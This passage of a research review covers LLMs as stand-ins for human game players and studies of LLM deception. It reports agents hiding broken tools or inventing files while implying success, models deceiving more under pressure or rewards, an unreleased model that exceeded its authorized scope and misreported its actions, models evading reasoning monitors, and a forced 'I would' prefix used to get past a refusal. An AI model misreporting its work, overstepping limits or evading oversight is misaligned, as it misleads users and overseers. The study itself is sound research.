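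*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) examines how to divide a limited human sample among survey questions before collecting any answers. In a study of games, it would make sense to recruit more people for the games that the language model is likely to predict badly.

### People play differently against machines

A human sample can correct a model's predictions only if the people were in the situation the model is meant to predict. People expect different things from machines than from other people, and they play accordingly. Having each person play against a model is convenient because nobody has to wait for a partner, but it may not show how they would play against another person.

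In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Darija Barak and Miguel Costa-Gomes had 72 students play a three-player beauty contest, in which the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude, for a prize of £3. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. The share of students who chose 0, the equilibrium, was 4 percent against people and 15 percent against the models.

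Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to 0, and four expected them to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize. Both expectations were wrong. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, each chose 50, so any guess below 50 would have won.

The students always played against people first, so some may have guessed lower against the models because they had thought about the game for longer. In three of the four sessions, they had played several similar games before the relevant one. Among these students, the difference in averages was only 4 points and no longer statistically significant, though 0 was still more common against the models. So the experiment is better evidence that some people change their strategy completely than that everybody guesses a little lower.

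People's feelings about machines, as well as their expectations, can affect how they behave toward them. Fabian Dvorak and colleagues found that people trusted and cooperated less in two-player games when ChatGPT made the other player's decisions. This drop did not appear when people were unsure whether they faced a person or ChatGPT.

If researchers used data from people playing against machines as their human comparison, they could mistake distrust of machines for a general lack of trust. A model that matched the data would be a poor stand-in for people playing with one another. The same caution applies to the online games of So Long Sucker, in which each person faced three models. Such data is the right comparison only for studying how people treat machines.

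### How to test a model for a strategic study

Suppose researchers want to study several hundred versions of a bargaining game but can only afford to run forty with people. Before relying on a model for the rest, they could take these steps:

1. Write new rules. Ask the model to recite the instructions of the closest published game, and change the payoffs enough that the published results no longer give the answer.
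2. Describe each game in several ways without changing its rules. If a paraphrase moves the model's choices as much as a real change in the rules does, the model isn't stable enough to use.
3. Register the forecasts before anybody plays, along with the exact version of the model, the date, the prompts and the method of scoring.
4. Pick the forty games at random and have people play them against other people, for real money and with the same instructions as the model.
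5. Compare the full distribution of choices in each game, not only the average. Score random guessing and the Nash equilibrium in the same way, and measure how far apart two randomly chosen halves of the human sample are.

If the model matches the human choices about as closely as the two halves of those choices match each other, the researchers have good grounds for using it in the remaining versions of that game, though not in other games. If it falls short of that but still beats random guessing and the equilibrium, they should keep a human sample in every important comparison and use the model's predictions to make the comparison more precise. A model that doesn't beat random guessing might still help them choose which rules to test next, if its choices moved in the same direction as people's when the rules changed.

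## What the results say about the models' own strategic ability

A model that fails every test for replacing human subjects may still be a strong player. In the rock-paper-scissors games of Wang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, partly because their choices were unlike people's. In the two-player beauty contest, o1-preview was a poor stand-in for people because it played almost perfectly. Models that resemble people can also play badly. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to people in the Barcelona games but did badly in Colonel Blotto, and Centaur matched groups of people fairly well but rarely won a beauty contest.

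We can't infer that a model is a weak strategist just from its failure to imitate human strategists. That inference is more reasonable when the best move depends on what people will do. In the beauty contest, for example, Llama 4 Maverick guessed far too low to win against students, so it failed at strategy as well as prediction. Even in such games, a player can do well by predicting people's choices without copying them.

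### Imitating a liar

A model can also imitate human liars well without being inclined to lie itself. Suppose a researcher asks a model to simulate the senders in Gneezy's experiment. In a good simulation, the senders would lie as often as the real ones did. The model would be doing what the researcher asked, and it might never mislead the researcher.

Earlier results show that a model can predict or copy a behavior without adopting it. GPT-4 predicted that its partner in the Battle of the Sexes would take turns, but still kept choosing its own favorite. GPT-4o matched the human choices in the 11–20 game after fine-tuning on those choices, and the same method could presumably teach a model any rate of lying. Failing to imitate liars isn't evidence of honesty. When GPT-4o played a snack thief, its routes were about as direct as an honest roommate's, but they also repeatedly went through walls,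 so the directness may reflect poor route planning.

Fine-tuning a model on lies may be riskier than asking for lies in a prompt, because fine-tuning changes the model itself. Some researchers have made models dishonest through further training, so anyone who trains a model on records of human lies should check whether its behavior changes in other tasks.

To find out whether a model can deceive and whether it tends to, researchers have to test each directly. What a false statement shows depends on what led to it:

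| What led to the deception | Example | What a high rate shows |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt sets a goal that requires deception | Keeping a burglar away from a valuable object | The model can work out which statement misleads |
| The game rewards deception | Lying to an opponent to stop them scoring | The model can see that a lie would pay and will tell one in a game |
| Nobody asked for it or rewarded it | Claiming to have read a file that wouldn't open | The model tends to mislead people in ordinary work |

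### Misleading a burglar

*Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) reports an early test of models' ability to deceive, run in July 2023. In one task, the model is in a house with a burglar who wants to steal an expensive object. The burglar asks which of two rooms holds the object, and the prompt says the model wants to prevent the theft. In another task, the model has to stick a label naming the expensive object on one of two boxes before the burglar arrives. Hagendorff used 240 versions of each task, half with the options in reverse order.

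GPT-4 chose the deceptive option in 98 percent of the room tasks and all of the label tasks. ChatGPT did so in 90 and 98 percent, respectively. The much older GPT-2 XL scored about the 50 percent expected from guessing. Models that did better on false-belief questions also tended to deceive more successfully, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.67, though the sample was only ten models.

This is good evidence that by 2023 some models could work out which of two simple actions would mislead somebody. It isn't evidence that they were inclined to mislead, because the prompt supplied the goal and only deception could achieve it. ChatGPT often responded to the room tasks by refusing to assist in illegal activities. Hagendorff got answers from the same model by telling it to begin with "I would", so its ability to deceive was greater than its willingness.

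### Keeping track of who knows what

In a harder test, the model must decide for itself whether a lie would help. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) had 28 models released since May 2024 play a text game between two teams of two. Players enter and leave a room while others move objects between containers. One player then has to name what is in a container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, the model can ask somebody about a container, tell somebody truthfully or falsely what is in one, or pass. Asking or telling loses half a point, and passing loses nothing.

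Suppose an opponent is about to answer and has the right object in mind, but left the room early and can't be sure that nobody has moved it. If the model passes, the opponents gain a point. If it lies, it loses half a point, and the opponents gain a point only if the lie fails. If the opponent believes the lie with probability p, the model's team falls behind by an average of 0.5 + (1 − p) points when it lies and by 1 point when it passes, so lying is better only when p is above one half. If the opponent already has the wrong object in mind, a lie wastes half a point.

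When they had to answer without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any of the tasks. Some newer models matched people at working out what a teammate knew, but none could reliably tell when it had missed something itself by being out of the room. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on all the tasks. Ten people also did well, but Ackerman recruited them through online groups about AI alignment and uses their results only to show that the tasks are clear and possible.

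Reasoning also made the models more deceptive. They lied more often and were better at saving their lies for cases where a lie could help, whereas without reasoning they tended to give true information to whoever was about to answer, including opponents. But the newest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than earlier ones. Ackerman suggests that these companies' character training may be the reason. If so, the models have become more able to deceive but less inclined to do it.

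Ackerman also tested whether models without written reasoning fail because they lose track of who believes what. For this test, the prompt replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The table shows the average scores of the models that had at least partly succeeded before.

| What the model had to do | With the story | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Notice whether it knows the answer itself | 53% | 92% |
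| Notice whether a teammate knows | 89% | 98% |
| Notice whether a teammate's belief is true | 64% | 97% |
| Treat teammates and opponents differently | 61% | 77% |
| Lie when a lie could help, and pass otherwise | 15% | 29% |

The list removed most of the difficulty with beliefs, but the models still rarely lied at the right moments. Their average of 29 percent is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 56 percent. The models may not have seen that a lie would help, or they may have been unwilling to tell one. They may also have doubted that it would work, reasonably, since every player knows from the rules that others may lie. A low score for strategic lying therefore doesn't show a lack of ability.

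### Decrypto

The board game Decrypto tests whether players can communicate with a partner without an opponent understanding them. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) turns it into a test for models. An encoder and a decoder share four numbered secret words, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, the encoder gets a code such as 2-3-4 and gives a hint for each corresponding word, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". The decoder and an interceptor, who doesn't know the secret words, both guess the code. The team loses if the decoder is wrong twice or the interceptor is right twice, and wins if it lasts eight turns.

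The encoder in this game has to judge what a listener can work out from the information they have. Deceivers need the same skill, though nobody in this game has to say anything false.

Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games by human teams against Llama 3.1 70B as the interceptor. They then replayed the games with the same hints and the same interceptor guesses, but with a model in place of the human decoder:

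| Decoder | Games won | Average length in turns |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 40% | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 17% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 5.2 |

The people did better than every model, but ten games is a small sample. The replay also put the models at a disadvantage because the hints were written for a different decoder. In a live game, an encoder who saw the decoder misread a hint could choose the next ones differently.

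The researchers also asked models playing the encoder to predict the interceptor's guess. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 and most of the others predicted on nearly every turn that the interceptor would get the code right, but it did so only about 52 percent of the time. They did this even on the first turn, when the interceptor has no earlier hints and can only guess among 24 possible codes. The models had the secret words in their own prompts and predicted as if the interceptor had them too. Telling them that the interceptor didn't know the words made no difference.

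Llama 3.1 70B, an older model without reasoning training, avoided this mistake. It was also slightly better than the reasoning models at recognizing that it, or another interceptor, couldn't have known the secret words before they were revealed. Lupu and colleagues conclude that newer reasoning models are significantly worse at some theory-of-mind tasks. However, Llama predicted the interceptor's actual guesses less accurately than the other models. A model that always predicts the correct code would be right about 52 percent of the time here, so accuracy is a poor measure of whether it has taken the interceptor's point of view. Every model scored 10 percent or less when the task was to reproduce its own earlier wrong guess or to attribute the same guess to another interceptor.

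These results seem to conflict with Ackerman's, where reasoning helped a lot. One likely reason is that Ackerman's stories specify who was in the room at each point, so a model can write out the facts and check them, whereas in Decrypto it has to set aside information in its own prompt. The Decrypto results also come from 2024 and early 2025 models, and the strongest 2026 models might not make the same mistakes.

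### Agents that hide their failures

Games reward deception, so they are a poor guide to what a model does when nobody wants to be deceived. Better evidence comes from agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as web search and file readers. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested agents based on 11 models on 200 ordinary tasks that couldn't be completed as requested. The prompts contained no request to lie and no threat of a penalty for failing. The researchers counted an agent as deceptive if its final report implied success when the record of its actions showed failure.

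| Problem | What the agent did | Average of 11 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file reader doesn't work | Answered without reporting this | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| The file lacks the information | Answered without reporting this | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 42.5% |
| There is no download tool | Didn't report the failed download | 72.0% | 72.5% |
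| There is no download tool | Invented the file | 22.3% | 5.0% |
| The file doesn't exist online | Didn't report this | 60.7% | 0% |
| The file doesn't exist online | Invented the file | 45.0% | 0% |

The invented files are the strongest evidence. Some agents wrote a medical record or policy report themselves, saved it under the requested name and analyzed it as though they had downloaded it. Guo and colleagues didn't count an agent as deceptive if it gave any hint that the file was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote such files but labelled them, which is why its deception rates are so low.

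An agent's failure to report a broken tool is harder to interpret. In some cases the agent's own log showed that it had found nothing, yet it reported a specific number, such as the dose of a drug. But many of the tasks also required a fixed answer format, such as one of several options, which left little room to explain a problem. When the researchers dropped this requirement for three models, the share of failures the models hid fell from between 87.5 and 95 percent to between 47.5 and 72.5 percent, so the format explains only part of the silence. Telling the same models not to guess and to report problems also helped, but they still hid between 25 and 50 percent of failures.

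Guo and colleagues suggest that training rewards answers that look complete and helpful, and that agents treat error messages as minor setbacks. If so, an agent can mislead its user without planning to. The user ends up with the same false belief whether or not the agent planned it, but the remedy may differ. Clearer error messages could help an agent that overlooks failures but would do little to stop one that conceals them.

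### What pressure and rewards change

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested nine more recent models in *DECEPEVAL*. They wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks. The two versions in each pair had the same facts, files and tools, but one was neutral and the other added pressure, a reward, weak oversight or a conflicting goal. In one pressured version, for example, an editor warns that missing the deadline could mean being replaced. The table shows how often the models deceived in each version, with the neutral one first.

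| Model | Using tools | Coding | Long projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% → 37% | 2% → 32% | 2% → 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% → 36% | 20% → 64% | 58% → 83% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6% → 55% | 5% → 40% | 3% → 99.6% |
| Average of nine models | 10% → 51% | 10% → 37% | 31% → 87% |

The neutral figures are the better measure of unprompted deception. They are mostly low, but Claude Opus 5 misrepresented its work in more than half of the neutral long projects. A low neutral rate also isn't enough to call a model honest, as Grok 4.5 shows.

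Some of the added text is close to an instruction to deceive. In one task, an agent assessing a claim is told in the prompt that the department wants to keep the original conclusion without reopening the review. An agent that obeys will probably hide the evidence against that conclusion. Such instructions can't explain the whole effect, because in the tasks with tools, offering a reward produced the highest rates for eight of the nine models.

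Adding inducements didn't always increase deception. With a reward alone, Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.7 percent of the tasks and refused 24.2 percent. When Xu and colleagues also added pressure, a conflicting goal and weak oversight, it deceived in 19.3 percent and refused 57 percent. The extra text seems to have made the temptation obvious. This result comes from one model, with the inducements added in one order.

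More capable models tended to deceive less in the tasks with tools and slightly more in coding. The neutral rates are much lower than in the study by Guo and colleagues, but this doesn't show that newer models are more honest, because Guo's study counted many cases of silence and used different tasks. Xu and colleagues compare their results with theories of why people commit fraud, but neither study had people do the same work, so we can't tell whether human employees with the same broken tools and deadlines would mislead their managers more or less often.

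### A model that OpenAI didn't release

This kind of behavior can lead a company to hold back a model. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorized scope and one of reporting its own actions. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) describes the deception as failing to give an accurate account of what the model had done, which is much like what Guo's agents did.

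The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, clearly shows that a model's ability to misbehave doesn't imply an inclination to do so. OpenAI found that models of this class could evade the systems that monitor their written reasoning, but largely in tests that instructed them to. In OpenAI's alignment evaluations, GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The next version did worse at staying within its authorized scope, so newer models aren't reliably better or worse behaved than their predecessors.

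### Does a poor grasp of people limit deception?

There are reasons to think that models' errors in predicting people make them worse at deception. A model that assumes a listener already knows the truth, as most models did in Decrypto, will have no reason to lie or will choose a lie that doesn't fit what the listener believes. Deceiving a suspicious person over a long conversation also requires tracking what that person has heard and detecting when they start to doubt it. People beat models easily at So Long Sucker, though that is only weak evidence that they saw through the models' lies.

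But many deceptions don't depend on understanding a particular person. o3 persuaded about half of its human targets after asking them almost nothing. An agent that invents a file needs even less insight, because the user sees only the final report and any plausible file is enough. Users are then protected mainly by being able to check the work, which may be why the agents in Xu's study deceived least in coding, where tests can expose a false claim.

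Experts also disagree about how companies should handle the risk. After OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Another safety researcher thought the terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, partly because the risk is hard to evaluate before release.

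The overall risk depends on both how often a model tries to mislead people and how good it is at misleading them. A model that tries in 2 percent of tasks and succeeds in 90 percent of its attempts will deceive people in 1.8 percent of tasks. A model that tries in 50 percent of tasks and succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts will deceive them in 5 percent. If the second model understood people better, it could do far more harm without trying more often.

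### Measuring the limit

Researchers could extend Ackerman's list of beliefs to real conversations to measure how much a poor understanding of people limits current models. Each model would try to convince human volunteers, who have agreed to a study that may involve deception, of a specific false belief. In half of the conversations, the model would also receive an accurate summary of what the volunteer knows, wants and suspects. If it succeeded 40 percent of the time without the summary and 70 percent with it, lack of insight would account for the 30-point difference. If the rates were 40 and 42 percent, better insight would hardly matter. Researchers should also test human deceivers with and without the summary, since it might help anyone.

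The experiment should include some volunteers who have been warned and can ask questions over several rounds, and others who see only a single message. A model's poor grasp of people should matter more with the first group. After each message, the researchers could ask the model how likely the volunteer is to believe the false claim, privately ask the volunteer whether they believe it, and score the model's forecasts by log-likelihood. If models with poor forecasts deceived people as often as models with good ones, they would be succeeding without understanding their targets.

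None of this would show how often a model misleads people without being asked to. To measure that, researchers should give the same models neutral tasks like those of Guo and Xu, with a mix of working and broken tools and free space to report problems. They should also give these tasks to paid human workers, to finally compare how often models and people hide a failure.
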